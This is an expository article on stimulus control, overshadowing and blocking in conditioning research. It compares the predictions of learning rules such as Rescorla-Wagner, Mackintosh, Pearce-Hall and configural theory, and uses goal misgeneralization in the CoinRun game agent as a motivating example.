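# Stimulus control, overshadowing and blocking as predictors of which feature a learner generalizes along

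## What it means for a feature to control behavior

Stimulus control, overshadowing and blocking are terms from the psychology of learning. They concern a common situation in which several features of the surroundings accompany a reward, and the learner comes to depend on one and neglect the others. It may not be clear which feature the learner depends on until the features appear separately.

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of each level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, the game's only reward (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). An agent (a program that learns by trial and reward) earns the same score whether it seeks the coin or the end of the level, so no amount of training on these levels distinguishes the two goals. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent this way and then moved the coin (*Goal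 Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

### Cues, outcomes and control

A cue is any feature of a situation that may come to signal an outcome, such as a tone, a color, or the wall at the end of a level. Researchers who work with artificial learners usually call a cue a "feature." The outcome is the event that the cue signals, such as food, a shock, or points in a game. Two or more cues presented together form a compound.

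Experimenters train animals in two main ways. In classical (or Pavlovian) conditioning, they pair a cue with an outcome whatever the animal does. For example, after a tone precedes a mild shock a few times, a rat stops pressing its lever for food when the tone sounds. In operant (or instrumental) conditioning, the outcome depends on the animal's own action, and a cue can signal whether the action will bring a reward. CoinRun uses this second kind of training. Oxford University Press' *Glossary*, which accompanies a textbook on learning, defines overshadowing and blocking as findings in classical conditioning, but stimulus control as something that happens to operant behavior. Applying a result from one kind of training to the other therefore requires evidence that it holds there too.

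Stimulus control is the degree to which changing or removing a cue changes the behavior. This definition leaves open what the learner has noticed or stored, which is why psychologists distinguish learning from performance. It also means that researchers have to alter a cue to show that it controls behavior, because watching the training situation is not enough, however long they watch.

The University of Louisiana's *Attention & Categorization* describes an experiment by Povinelli and Eddy in which chimpanzees learned to hold out a hand to an experimenter for a reward. The chimpanzees then had to choose between two experimenters, only one of whom could see them. They chose at random when one person had a bucket over the head and the other had a bucket at the side, and when one wore a blindfold over the eyes and the other wore it over the mouth. Without further training, they chose correctly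 only when one person faced them and the other faced away. The direction the person faced therefore controlled the begging, rather than the visibility of the eyes, although in ordinary life a person who faces a chimpanzee can usually see it too.

### The generalization gradient

An experimenter learns more by changing a cue in steps and recording the behavior at each step than by removing the cue. The best-known example is Guttman and Kalish's 1956 experiment, in which pigeons pecked a key lit from behind by a single wavelength of light (550 nanometers, a green, for the birds whose results Tufts University redraws). Pecks produced food only occasionally, after intervals of irregular length. Crowley (1977), in *Stimulus control of lever-holding responses by rats along a light intensity dimension*, explains that pigeons trained on this kind of schedule keep pecking for a long time after the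 food stops. Guttman and Kalish could therefore withhold the food, show a range of colors repeatedly in random order, and still collect enough pecks to draw a curve for a single bird. The birds pecked fastest at the training color and more slowly the further a color was from it.

Such a curve is called a generalization gradient. Crowley lists similar gradients for the angle of a line, the brightness of a light, the tilt of the cage floor and the flow of air. They have been found in rats, monkeys, goldfish and people as well as pigeons. In 1981, Honig and Urcuioli reviewed the work that grew out of the original paper. The first section of their review covers how generalization relates to stimulus control.

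The slope of the response curve measures how strongly a feature controls behavior. If pecking falls off steeply as the color changes, the behavior depends heavily on color. A flat curve means that changing the color does not affect pecking, so the behavior does not depend on color.

Jenkins and Harrison obtained flat curves with sound. In the University of Louisiana's account, one group of their pigeons could earn food only while the lights in the box were on, and a 1,000-hertz tone came on with the lights. When the experimenters later played tones from 300 to 3,500 hertz, these birds pecked equally at every pitch. A second group had earned food during the 1,000-hertz tone but not during a 950-hertz tone, and its curve had the usual peak. *Searching for nothing* reports that the curve also peaked for pigeons that received food during the tone and none without it. The Louisiana chapter treats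 the flat curve as evidence in an old dispute over whether gradients are innate. The result could also be read, though the chapter doesn't read it this way, as a case in which light and tone always coincided and pitch gained no control over pecking. The curve doesn't show whether the presence of some tone mattered to these birds, because the experimenters would have had to turn the sound off to test that.

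Lashley and Wade offered another explanation for flat gradients. They held that animals initially treat all values along a dimension as equivalent and learn to tell them apart only through training, so a flat gradient would reflect an undeveloped discrimination rather than a neglected cue. The evidence is mixed. Riley and Leuin raised birds only in 589-nanometer light and trained them to peck at a disk of that color. The birds still pecked more at 569 nanometers than at 550, showing a gradient without any earlier experience of other colors. Kerr, Ostapoff and Rubel, however, raised birds with a single sound and got flat gradients. A flat gradient therefore shows that behavior does not depend on the dimension at the time of the test, but it does not show why.

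How much a feature controls behavior depends on when it is tested. Hearst and Koresko trained four groups of pigeons to peck at a disk with an upright line on it and then varied the line's angle. After two 50-minute sessions of training, the birds pecked about 50% more at the upright line than at a horizontal one, and after 14 sessions they pecked more than three times as much. A longer delay between training and test generally has the opposite effect, broadening the generalization gradient.

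### Overshadowing and blocking

A gradient measures control by one cue. Overshadowing and blocking concern how another cue present in training affects that control. The table shows both designs, where A and B are cues and a plus sign means that the outcome follows.

| Effect | Group | First phase | Second phase | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overshadowing | Experimental | none | AB+ | B |
| | Comparison | none | B+ | B |
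| Blocking | Experimental | A+ | AB+ | B |
| | Comparison | none | AB+ | B |

Overshadowing occurs when a cue controls behavior less after being trained together with another cue than after being trained alone. One group is trained with cues A and B as a compound, and the other with B alone. B precedes the outcome equally often in both groups, so any difference in responding to B at test comes from the presence of A during training. Some experiments make this comparison within each participant. *Attribute Conditioning is insensitive to cue competition*, for example, pairs the outcome with a compound and also with a separate cue, C, presented alone. *Category Relevance Attenuates Overshadowing in Human Predictive Learning* has people rate how strongly each cue predicts the outcome, then subtracts the rating of the cue trained in the compound from the rating of the cue trained alone, with zero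 meaning no overshadowing.

Definitions of overshadowing vary slightly. Oxford University Press reserves the term for a weak cue that gains less control because it was trained with a more salient one, meaning one that the learner notices more strongly and learns about faster. *Temporal and Spatial Contiguity Are Necessary for Competition Between Events* applies it to a signal that has less control after training in a compound than a signal trained alone, regardless of which was stronger to begin with. The broader definition is more useful here because it doesn't build an explanation into the term. Overshadowing is not inevitable. In flavor aversion learning, a weak odor can gain more control when it is trained with a salient taste, an effect the glossary calls compound potentiation.

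Blocking is weaker control by a cue that is added after another cue already predicts the outcome. *Selectivity in associative learning* describes how Kamin pioneered the procedure with rats, using a noise and a light as cues. In the first phase, the learner trains on cue A alone. In the second, it trains on A and B together, where B is redundant because A already predicts the outcome. A comparison group also trains on A and B together, but without first learning about A. Any control B loses just because A is present is lost in both groups, so the remaining difference between them comes from the first phase.

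This design has a confound, because the experimental group has also met the outcome more often. Testing both conditions in the same learner removes it. In an example from *Three Ways That Non-associative Knowledge May Affect Associative Learning Processes*, participants first learn that apples (A) cause an allergic reaction. They then see A paired with a new food, B, and two other new foods, C and D, paired with each other. The reaction follows both pairs. B, C and D have preceded the reaction equally often, but associative theories predict that B will call it to mind less strongly than C or D, because A had already led participants to expect it.

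### Testing cues apart and testing them against each other

After training on a compound, an experimenter can find out about the cues in two ways, and it is easy to confuse the answers.

An element test presents each trained cue alone. *The role of selective attention in implicit learning* describes one in which people searched a display for a target. During training, both the shape and the color of the surrounding items predicted the target's location. Later, one block of trials kept the colors but removed the distinctive shapes, and another kept the shapes but made every item white. If people had learned about shape and color independently, the benefits of each cue alone should add up to the benefit of having both. A smaller sum would mean that they had either learned the combination as a unit or let one cue overshadow the other.

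A cue-conflict test keeps both cues but arranges them so that they point to different responses. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, where color and shape always indicated the same target. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it usually went to the gem. Moving the coin in CoinRun also creates a conflict test, between an object and a position.

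An element test measures how a learner responds to each cue alone, and a conflict test measures which cue it follows when the two disagree. Suppose a pigeon pecks 40 times a minute at a color alone and 30 times a minute at a shape alone, so both cues have considerable control. Given a choice between them, it might still choose the color nearly every time, and an experimenter who ran only the conflict test could wrongly conclude that it had learned nothing about shape. Similarly, the CoinRun agent's run past the coin doesn't show what it would do in a level where the coin was the only cue. Element tests can mislead too. A learner that has associated the whole compound with the outcome may respond weakly to each part, and removing a cue also makes the scene less familiar, which can reduce responding regardless of what the cue signaled.

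Averages from either test can hide how individual learners respond. An experiment by Wildemann and Holland, which Crowley describes, suggests that a learner under conflict may alternate between responses rather than compromise. Pigeons pecked at a strip with five zones, and the pitch of a tone signaled which zone would be rewarded. When birds trained on the second and fourth tones heard the third, they divided their pecks about equally between the second and fourth zones. The average position of those pecks would lie in the third zone, which the birds hardly pecked. Similarly, an even split in a cue-conflict test may come from learners that each alternate between two cues, or from a group in which half follow one cue and half the other. Distinguishing these cases requires individual records.

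### The question of prediction

Machine learning has two terms for problems that arise when a cue other than the one the designer intended controls behavior. A shortcut is a feature that gives the right answer in training but not in the situations the designer cares about. Goal misgeneralization is competent behavior in new situations directed at something other than what the designer rewarded. It differs from ordinary failure because the agent remains competent. For example, an agent rewarded for reaching a coin has misgeneralized its goal if it clears every pit but runs past the coin, but not if it falls into the first pit.

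Both terms describe the failure after the fact. A harder question is whether anyone can predict which feature will control behavior in new situations. A century of conditioning experiments might help, and they suggest looking at three factors. The first is the salience of each cue, which can come from physical intensity or past experience. The second is validity, meaning how well a cue predicts the outcome compared with the other cues present. If food follows every light but only half of the tones, the light has the higher validity. The third is the order of training, as in blocking.

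CoinRun is a hard case because the coin and the end of the level predict the reward equally well, and both are present from the first level. Neither validity nor order favors one over the other, which leaves salience or something like it. Langosco and colleagues remark that moving right "appears to be easier for the agent to learn" than moving to the coin, which is plausible, but they offer this explanation after seeing the result. Salience can't predict which cue an agent will follow if the only evidence that the cue was salient is that the agent followed it. Making a forecast requires measuring salience separately in advance, for instance by testing how fast the same kind of learner picks up each cue when it trains on that cue alone.

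## Learning rules and the winner each one predicts

A forecast requires a learning rule as well as an advance measurement of salience. The rule takes the salience of each cue, its validity and the order of training, and gives the strength each cue will have at the end. Psychologists have proposed several such rules. They predict the same outcome for many ordinary experiments, so telling them apart requires experiments designed to do so.

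### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Rescorla and Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, proposed the rule that later theories either build on or argue with. It assigns each cue an associative strength, V, which is the amount of the outcome that the cue predicts, and it adjusts that strength after every trial. In the notation of Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, the change for a cue A is:

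ΔV_A = α_A β (λ − V_T)

α_A is the salience of cue A, and β is the effectiveness of the outcome, such as the intensity of a shock. Both lie between 0 and 1, and together they set the speed of learning. λ is the maximum strength the outcome can support, and it is zero on trials without the outcome. V_T is the combined strength of all the cues present, including A. The bracketed term is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the cues together predicted.

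Comparing λ with the total strength of the cues was a new idea. Earlier theories, such as Bush and Mosteller's, compared λ with the strength of each cue alone, so two cues trained together would each reach λ as though the other were absent, and neither would overshadow the other.

In this example, A has a salience of 0.4 and B a salience of 0.1, and β and λ are both 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. The table shows the progress of a learner trained on both cues together and, for comparison, one trained on B alone.

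| Trial | Error before the trial | A | B | B trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.175 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Many | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

A gains four times as much strength as B on every trial, so their strengths stay in that ratio until they add up to 1 and the error disappears. B's strength stops at 0.2, whereas it would slowly reach 1 if B were trained alone. After the first trial, however, B has the same strength whether it is trained with A or alone, because neither cue predicts anything before that trial. According to the rule, overshadowing therefore needs at least two trials.

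### From strengths to generalization

The strengths add, so their sum predicts how the learner will respond in a new situation. If A has a strength of 0.8 and B has 0.2, removing B lowers the learner's prediction by a fifth, while removing A lowers it by four-fifths. A change that removes only the weak cue may therefore go almost unnoticed.

Predicting behavior from cue strengths requires a further assumption. The rule implies that a stronger cue produces a stronger response, but it doesn't give the number of pecks for a strength of 0.2. In a cue-conflict test, for example, a learner that always follows the stronger cue will choose A every time, whereas one that divides its choices in proportion to strength will choose A on 80% of trials.

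Strengths can also be negative. Suppose food follows A alone but not A and B together. A ends at 1, and B ends at −1 so that the two sum to 0. An element test could miss this, because a cue at −1 and a cue at 0 may both produce no response. The experimenter can tell them apart by adding B to another cue that predicts food, since a negative B suppresses the response. Pearce and Bouton point out that learning is also slow if food later follows such a cue.

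### Blocking, with an index

The same bracketed error term also predicts blocking. Suppose the two cues are equally salient, with αβ = 0.3 for each, and λ is still 1. Each trial on A alone leaves 70% of the previous error, so after eight trials the error is 0.7⁸, or 0.058, and A's associative strength is 0.942. When B is then added, the two cues share the remaining 0.058 equally, and B ends at 0.029. In a comparison group without the earlier training on A, the cues share the full 1 and B ends at 0.5, so the blocked cue reaches only about 6% of its control value.

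The blocking index is one minus that ratio. In general, if the learning rate for A is r and the first phase lasts n trials, the error left when B arrives is (1 − r)^n. B then takes some fraction f of the available error. The fraction is the same in both groups, so it cancels:

blocking index = 1 − f(1 − r)^n / f = 1 − (1 − r)^n

Two trials on A at a rate of 0.3 would block B by half, and 20 would block it almost completely. *Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025), which matches conditioning theories to components of language models, proves this formula and shows that the number of compound trials doesn't affect the index. However many there are, B takes up the same fraction of the error in both groups, though the error is large in one and small in the other. For the same reason, the salience of B doesn't affect the index, and this will help distinguish the theories.

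### Many answers fit, and training picks one

The rule is also a simple case of gradient descent, the method that engineers use to train neural networks. Gradient descent nudges each adjustable number in a model in the direction that reduces the error. Take the squared error on a compound trial:

E = ½(λ − V_A − V_B)²

The slope of E with respect to V_A is −(λ − V_A − V_B). A step downhill therefore adds a fraction of (λ − V_A − V_B) to V_A, which is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with that fraction in place of αβ. Differences in salience between cues correspond to different step sizes.

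Engineers had independently arrived at the Rescorla-Wagner formula in 1960, and they call it the Widrow-Hoff rule or the delta rule. *Keeping it simple* (2020) classes it as stochastic gradient descent, which updates using the current example rather than the whole training set. *A learning perspective on the emergence of abstractions* (2020) attributes the match between the two rules to Rescorla and Wagner's decision to sum over all the cues present. Qiao credits Sutton and Barto with pointing out in 1981 that the rules are identical.

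Seen this way, the trouble with compound training is that it has no unique answer. Any two strengths that add up to 1 predict the reward perfectly, including 0.8 and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, 1 and 0, and even 1.5 and −0.5. On a graph with V_A along one axis and V_B along the other, these answers lie on a straight line, and learning stops where it reaches the line. The saliences fix the direction of travel, and earlier training fixes the starting point. For B, the end point is:

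final V_B = starting V_B + [α_B / (α_A + α_B)] × (λ − starting total)

In overshadowing, both cues start with no associative strength, and the more salient one gains more of it. In blocking, cue A has already gained most of the available strength from earlier training, so little is left for the two cues to gain together. Once the cues together predict the outcome perfectly, more compound training changes neither result because there is no error left to learn from.

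Trials that separate the cues change the outcome. If the experimenter mixes rewarded trials of A and B as a pair with unrewarded trials of A alone, the only strengths that fit are 0 for A and 1 for B. Salience then affects how fast the learner reaches these strengths, but not what they are. CoinRun's training levels contain no trials of this kind. The calculation applies exactly only to learners that add up fixed inputs. A network with several layers also learns which features to extract, so nobody can read its saliences from a list of settings.

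Rescorla and Wagner treated a cue as either present or absent and let its intensity affect only α, so a cue with twice the salience of its partner takes two-thirds of the prediction. In the version that Qiao uses, as in a neural network, each cue has an intensity x that multiplies its strength when the learner makes a prediction and also scales the change in strength after the trial. Suppose A has an intensity of 2 and B an intensity of 1. V_A grows twice as fast as V_B, and learning stops with the strengths at 0.4 and 0.2. A then contributes 2 × 0.4, or 0.8, to the prediction, and B contributes 0.2. Because intensity affects both learning and responding, each cue's contribution is proportional to the square of its intensity. A feature twice as intense as its partner therefore takes four-fifths of the prediction, and one three times as intense takes nine-tenths.

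### Relative validity and an easily missed assumption

In the examples so far, A and B predict the outcome equally well. The relative-validity design tests what happens to a cue, X, when the cues presented with it become better predictors. In one group, reward follows every AX trial and no BX trials. In the other, reward follows half of the AX trials and half of the BX trials. X is rewarded half the time in both groups, but only in the first can the learner use A and B to predict which trials will be rewarded. In animal experiments, X generally ends up with less control in the first group.

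Whether the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts this result depends on β. If the cues are equally salient, each trial changes the strength of X by as much as it changes the strength of the cue presented with X. So if all three strengths start at zero, V_X always equals V_A + V_B.

In the first group, learning settles when AX predicts 1 and BX predicts 0, so V_A is 1 − V_X and V_B is −V_X. Substituting these gives:

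V_X = (1 − V_X) − V_X, so V_X = 1/3

A ends at 2/3 and B at −1/3.

In the second group no set of strengths predicts every trial. The prediction for each compound hovers around a level, S, at which the gains on rewarded trials cancel the losses on unrewarded ones. If learning is equally fast on both kinds of trial, S is 1/2. V_A and V_B each equal 1/2 − V_X, and:

V_X = 2(1/2 − V_X), so V_X = 1/3

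X has the same strength in both groups, and the rule predicts no effect at all.

If β is twice as large on rewarded trials, gains and losses in the second group balance when 2(1 − S) = S, which puts S at 2/3 and V_X at 4/9. V_X stays at 1/3 in the first group, because every trial there eventually becomes predictable and the learning rate no longer matters. X therefore ends up stronger in the second group, which is the effect. If β were instead twice as large on unrewarded trials, V_X would end at 2/9 in the second group and the effect would reverse.

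Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026) include separate learning rates for rewarded and unrewarded trials in *PALMS*, a program that simulates conditioning experiments under several theories, and they cite relative validity as one reason. *Analytical formulae for relative validity in Rescorla & Wagner* (Ghirlanda, 2015) solves the rule for this design and fits it to data that Wagner and colleagues collected in 1968. A good fit would be more convincing if someone had first measured the two rates in a different experiment. Unequal rates also matter in a dispute, described by Pearce and Bouton, over how people judge causes. Lober and Shanks showed that many of the objections to the rule hold only if the two rates are equal.

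The surroundings can act as a competing cue too. Rescorla found in 1968 that animals learned little about a signal when the outcome was just as likely without it as with it, although the two often occurred together. According to the rule, the experimental chamber gains strength from the unsignaled outcomes and blocks the signal. This explanation was an early success, but Pearce and Bouton review later experiments in which the surroundings affected responding to a cue even though the surroundings had no measurable association with the outcome.

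### Theories in which attention changes

Rescorla and Wagner acknowledged that experience might change a cue's salience but gave no equation for the change. Other theorists made this change central to their explanations. Pearce and Hall (1980) credit Dickinson and Mackintosh with distinguishing two possible explanations of blocking. Either an expected outcome loses its ability to produce learning, or the redundant cue loses its ability to become associated with an outcome. The Rescorla-Wagner rule adopts the first explanation.

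Mackintosh took the second in 1975. In Mackintosh's equation, each cue learns from its own error:

ΔV_A = α_A β (λ − V_A)

Cues compete through α, which here stands for attention. Attention to a cue rises if it predicts the outcome better than all the other cues present combined, and otherwise falls. In the overshadowing example, A is at 0.4 and B is at 0.1 after the first trial. A's own error is 0.6 and B's is 0.9, so the learner attends more to A and less to B from then on.

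The two accounts of blocking make different predictions for the first compound trial. In Mackintosh's account, attention to B falls only after this trial and B's own error is still 1, so B gains as much as it would in the comparison group. With the numbers used above, B gains 0.3 on that trial under Mackintosh's equation but only 0.017 under the Rescorla-Wagner rule. An experiment with a single compound trial could in principle tell the two accounts apart, though a response after one trial is often hard to measure.

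Fixman and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation by changing the salience of the blocked cue. They simulated an experiment by McNally and Cole in which rats received 12 pairings of cue A with a mild shock, followed by four shocked trials with A and B together and four with two new cues, C and D. Rats show blocking if they freeze less to B than to D. All the cues had a salience of 0.15 in one simulation, while B and its control, D, had a salience of 0.30 in the other. For the attentional account, they used Le Pelley's extended version of Mackintosh's theory, which adds a term for total error.

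Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, greater salience strengthened both B and its control, D, so B's gain alone doesn't show that salience weakened blocking. With Fixman and colleagues' settings, B reached about 0.08 and D 0.19 in the first simulation, and B reached 0.13 and D 0.34 in the second. The difference between the cues nearly doubled, but B stayed at 39% of its control, as the blocking index requires. In the extended Mackintosh model, the extra salience barely helped B but still strengthened D a lot, so blocking grew stronger relative to the control. The program's developers suggest that the first phase had raised attention to A enough to offset B's added salience.

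There is good evidence that learners sometimes pay more attention to features that have been useful before. Pearce and Bouton describe experiments in which animals learned, for example, that red patterns brought reward and blue ones did not, whatever the angle of the lines. When the animals then faced new colors and angles, they learned faster if color was again the relevant dimension than if angle was. Because the colors were new, they had no associative strength to carry over, so the most obvious explanation is that the animals had learned to attend to color.

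Pearce and Hall proposed nearly the opposite. Their argument was that a learner needs to attend to a cue while its meaning is uncertain, and can stop once the outcome is predictable. In the original form, attention to a cue equals the size of the total prediction error on the last trial with that cue:

α_A on trial n = |λ − V_T| on trial n − 1

In the blocking example, A and B together leave an error of 0.058 on the first compound trial, so attention to B drops to 0.058 on the second. B escapes blocking on the first trial, as it does in Mackintosh's theory. It then loses attention because the outcome is unsurprising, whereas in Mackintosh's theory it loses attention because A is a better predictor.

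A 1979 experiment by Hall and Pearce supports their view. They paired a cue with a weak shock 60 times and then with a stronger one. These animals learned about the stronger shock more slowly than animals new to the cue. Mackintosh's theory predicts faster learning, because the cue had been a good predictor. Pearce and Bouton could not reconcile this result with the experiments on relevant dimensions, and concluded that attention probably changes through more than one mechanism.

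Le Pelley later combined the two theories by multiplying their attention terms, and Fixman and colleagues tested the combination on learned irrelevance, in which a cue first appears at random with respect to the outcome and then starts to predict it. Animals learn most slowly about this cue, faster about a cue that previously appeared without any outcomes, and fastest about a new cue. A revised Pearce-Hall model put the first two in the wrong order. The extended Mackintosh model correctly made the random cue slowest but predicted no difference between the other two. Le Pelley's combination reproduced the full order, but so did Fixman and colleagues' own revision of the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

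Esber and Haselgrove's theory tries to obtain both kinds of attention from a single quantity. Sosa and Treviño (2026), in *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability*, a review of how salience changes with experience, adopt this theory because a simulation study had found that it outperformed its predecessors. They write the salience of a cue as:

α = φ + ε − k × (how well the surroundings predict the cue)

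Here φ is the salience the cue has from the start because of its intensity or contrast. The acquired salience, ε, grows with the sum of the cue's associations with the outcome and with the outcome's unexpected absence. The last term lowers the salience of a cue that has become a familiar part of the scene, and k, between 0 and 1, sets how much.

A reliable signal for food therefore gains salience, as Mackintosh held. So does a cue that food follows only half the time, as Pearce and Hall held, because surprising omissions raise salience as well as rewards. A familiar cue loses salience when nothing of consequence follows it. Sosa and Treviño note that such exposure can produce something like overshadowing, since a cue that has become part of the background competes poorly when reward arrives.

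In simple overshadowing, though, the theory is hard to distinguish from the Rescorla-Wagner rule. If inborn saliences are 0.4 and 0.1 and neither cue is familiar, the strengths start growing in a ratio of four to one. Acquired salience grows in proportion to strength, so it preserves that ratio, and the cues again end at about 0.8 and 0.2. The learning curves differ more. A faint cue's curve is S-shaped because the cue learns slowly at first and then speeds up as it gains salience, whereas with fixed salience the gains shrink from the first trial. Researchers have reported S-shaped curves, but Sosa and Treviño say nobody has yet established whether faint cues produce them systematically.

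Their review also uses an experiment by Treviño and colleagues to argue that the order of training matters. Mice swam through a Y-shaped maze in which a visual cue marked the arm with a hidden platform. Two groups saw the same pairs of cues, one from easy to difficult and the other from difficult to easy. The first group could still choose correctly when the cues were very similar, while the second performed at chance on equivalent pairs. Sosa and Treviño attribute the difference to how salience developed during training. They may be right, but any rule in which later learning starts from earlier strengths can produce order effects, so this result alone doesn't show that salience changed.

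### Learning the compound as a whole

All the theories above are elemental, meaning that each cue forms its own association with the outcome. Pearce's configural theory assumes that the learner associates the outcome with the whole pattern. A cue presented alone is then a new pattern that produces a response only to the extent that it resembles the old one. If one pattern has N₁ parts, the other has N₂, and they have C parts in common, their similarity is:

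similarity = C² / (N₁ × N₂)

The theory represents a cue's salience by its number of parts. If A has four parts and B has one, the compound has five, so its similarity to A is 16/(5 × 4), or 0.8, and its similarity to B is 1/(5 × 1), or 0.2. After long training on the compound, the learner responds to A at 80% of full strength and to B at 20%. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts the same percentages, so element tests alone can't determine which theory is right.

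Pearce's configural theory predicts a drop in response from compound to element even after a single trial, so B trained once with A should produce a weaker response than B trained once alone. Pearce and Bouton cite two studies that found such one-trial overshadowing. This result counts against the Rescorla-Wagner rule if it reflects competition between the cues and not just the strangeness of encountering only half of a familiar combination. In Pearce's theory, cue competition and this strangeness are the same effect.

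The two rules also predict different amounts of blocking. Pearce and Bouton do not work out this case, but it follows easily from their equations. Suppose A and B have one part each and the learner has fully learned about A. The compound's similarity to A is 1/2, so A already supplies half of the prediction for the compound, and training on the compound adds only the other half. B, which resembles the compound but not A, ends at half its control value, whereas the Rescorla-Wagner rule would leave it close to zero. If B has two parts, A supplies only a third of the prediction and B ends at two-thirds of its control value.

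An experimenter could therefore test these theories against each other by raising the salience of the added cue and dividing the response to it by the response to its control. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts that this ratio will not change, the extended Mackintosh model that it will fall, and configural theory that it will rise. Fixman and colleagues cite research in which salient cues were less likely to be blocked. That would favor configural theory if it holds for the ratio, but not if it holds only for the raw response to the blocked cue, which the Rescorla-Wagner rule also predicts will increase.

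Configural theory has the advantage in some tasks where a combination of cues signals something different from its parts. If food follows A alone and B alone but not the two together, adding the strengths of A and B predicts the largest response to the compound, yet animals learn not to respond to it. Wagner and Rescorla accounted for this by assuming that each combination creates an extra cue, which can gain negative strength.

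That repair doesn't cover every case. Redhead and Pearce gave pigeons food after A and after BC, but not after ABC. By the similarity formula, ABC overlaps with BC by 2/3 and with A by 1/3, so configural theory predicts that BC will be harder than A to tell apart from ABC. The Rescorla-Wagner equation predicts the opposite, because B and C together gain more strength than A and so differ more from the unrewarded compound. The pigeons had more trouble with BC, as configural theory predicts. Other tests, with new combinations of trained cues, have given conflicting results. Some were closer to what adding the strengths of the parts would produce, and others were closer to generalization from whole patterns.

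### Learned but masked

In the comparator hypothesis, which Miller and colleagues developed, cues compete at the test. *Cue competition as a retrieval deficit* (Denniston, Savastano and colleagues, 2003) describes a learner that associates any events that occur close together, with no role for prediction error. Training on A and X followed by shock forms links from X to the shock, from X to A, and from A to the shock. When X later appears alone, it brings the shock to mind both directly and through A. The learner responds only to the extent that the direct link is stronger than the product of the other two.

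Suppose the link from X to the shock has a strength of 0.6, while the link between X and A and the link from A to the shock each have a strength of 0.9. The indirect route from X to the shock, through A, has a strength of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. This exceeds the direct link's 0.6, so the animal shows little fear of X. For A, the more salient cue, the indirect route through X has a strength of 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. This is less than the direct link's 0.9, so the animal responds to A. Blocking works the same way, with the first phase strengthening the link from A to the shock.

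The hypothesis predicts a recovery that the original Rescorla-Wagner rule excludes. If the experimenter presents A repeatedly without the shock until its link falls to 0.1, the indirect route shrinks to 0.09, and fear of X should appear without further training of X. Denniston and colleagues obtained this recovery in rats, but several other laboratories have failed to find it. The possibility matters for forecasting generalization because a feature that seems to have no control might gain it when the dominant feature stops predicting reward.

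But recovery wouldn't prove that the learner had known about X all along, because it may have acquired the missing strength after training. Van Hamme and Wasserman revised the Rescorla-Wagner rule so that a cue has a negative α when it is absent but the learner expects it because its usual companion is present. Suppose A has a strength of 0.8 and appears without the outcome, so the error is −0.8. If the absent cue X has an α of −0.05, its strength rises by 0.04, and repeated trials on A alone can rebuild it.

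### Telling the theories apart

The table covers the case where both cues always precede the reward. "Ratio" means the response to a blocked cue divided by the response to its control.

| Theory | Predicted winner | Observation that would tell it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Rescorla-Wagner | The cue with greater salience or a head start from earlier training | Blocking on the first compound trial but no overshadowing after one trial; the ratio stays the same when the added cue is more salient |
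| Mackintosh | The cue that has predicted reward better so far | No blocking on the first compound trial, and faster learning about new cues from a dimension that was useful before |
| Pearce-Hall | The more salient or earlier cue at first; in later learning, the cue whose outcomes have been surprising | No blocking on the first compound trial, and faster learning about a cue with unpredictable outcomes than about a reliable one |
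| Esber-Haselgrove | The cue with the greatest inborn and acquired salience combined | Reliable and unreliable signals of reward both gain attention; faint cues learn along an S-shaped curve |
| Pearce's configural theory | The cue that makes up more of the compound | Overshadowing after one trial; partial blocking, with a ratio that rises when the added cue is more salient |
| Comparator hypothesis | The cue with the stronger link to reward, which masks the other at test | Responding to the weaker cue recovers after the stronger one appears repeatedly without reward; Van Hamme and Wasserman's revised rule also predicts this |

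## Animals trained on two cues at once

Under all of the rules above, a learner can come to depend on one cue of a pair and neglect the other. The most direct test is to train an animal on a compound of two cues from the start and then present each cue alone.

### Reynolds's two pigeons

In 1961, George Reynolds trained two pigeons with a key that showed a white shape on a colored background. Vila and Monroy (2015) describe the procedure in *La atención en el pichón después de 50 años*. A triangle on red alternated with a circle on green every three minutes. Pecks at the triangle on red brought food at irregular intervals averaging three minutes, while pecks at the circle on green brought nothing. After six sessions, Reynolds withheld the food and showed each shape on a black background and each color without a shape. One bird pecked mostly at the triangle, the other pecked mostly at red,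 and neither pecked much at the circle or at green.

Both birds had solved the same problem, but their success did not show that they depended on different parts of the display. Reynolds concluded that a pigeon may attend to only one of several aspects of a stimulus. Attention here means only stimulus control, so a bird attends to red if its pecking depends on red. Vila and Monroy point out that the experiment does not explain why one bird followed the shape and the other the color.

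In a second experiment, pecking the triangle brought food when a lamp at the side of the key was green, and pecking red brought food when the lamp was yellow. The part of the display that controlled the pecking came to depend on the lamp's color and even its brightness. So a pigeon may follow a cue in one setting that it ignores in another.

Reynolds's first experiment shows selective control, a weaker finding than overshadowing as defined earlier. Reynolds would have needed a comparison group trained on the triangle alone to show that red had reduced control by the triangle.

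Other researchers repeated the experiment and did not find the even split between shape and color. According to Vila and Monroy, Farthing and Hearst (1970) found that color gained more control than shape. Wilkie and Masson (1976), in *Attention in the pigeon*, and Kendall and Mills (1979) found much the same. Color is apparently the more salient cue for a pigeon pecking at a small lit key, and Reynolds's bird that followed the triangle looks like an exception.

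### The tone and the lit key

Jenkins and Harrison (1960) found flat gradients in pigeons trained with a single pitch, whereas Guttman and Kalish had found gradients with a clear peak in pigeons trained with a single color. This difference raised a puzzle about salience. The University of Louisiana's chapter considers whether pigeons simply have more practice at telling colors apart. Peterson's work lends that idea some support, since ducklings raised under light of a single wavelength, 589 nanometers, later gave fairly flat gradients for color, while ducklings raised in ordinary light gave steep ones.

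The two experiments also differed in where the cue was. In Guttman and Kalish's experiment, the color lit the key itself, so the bird saw it as it pecked. In Jenkins and Harrison's, the tone filled the box while the bird pecked at a key that was lit whenever food was available. The key light was a second cue, and it predicted food as reliably as the tone did.

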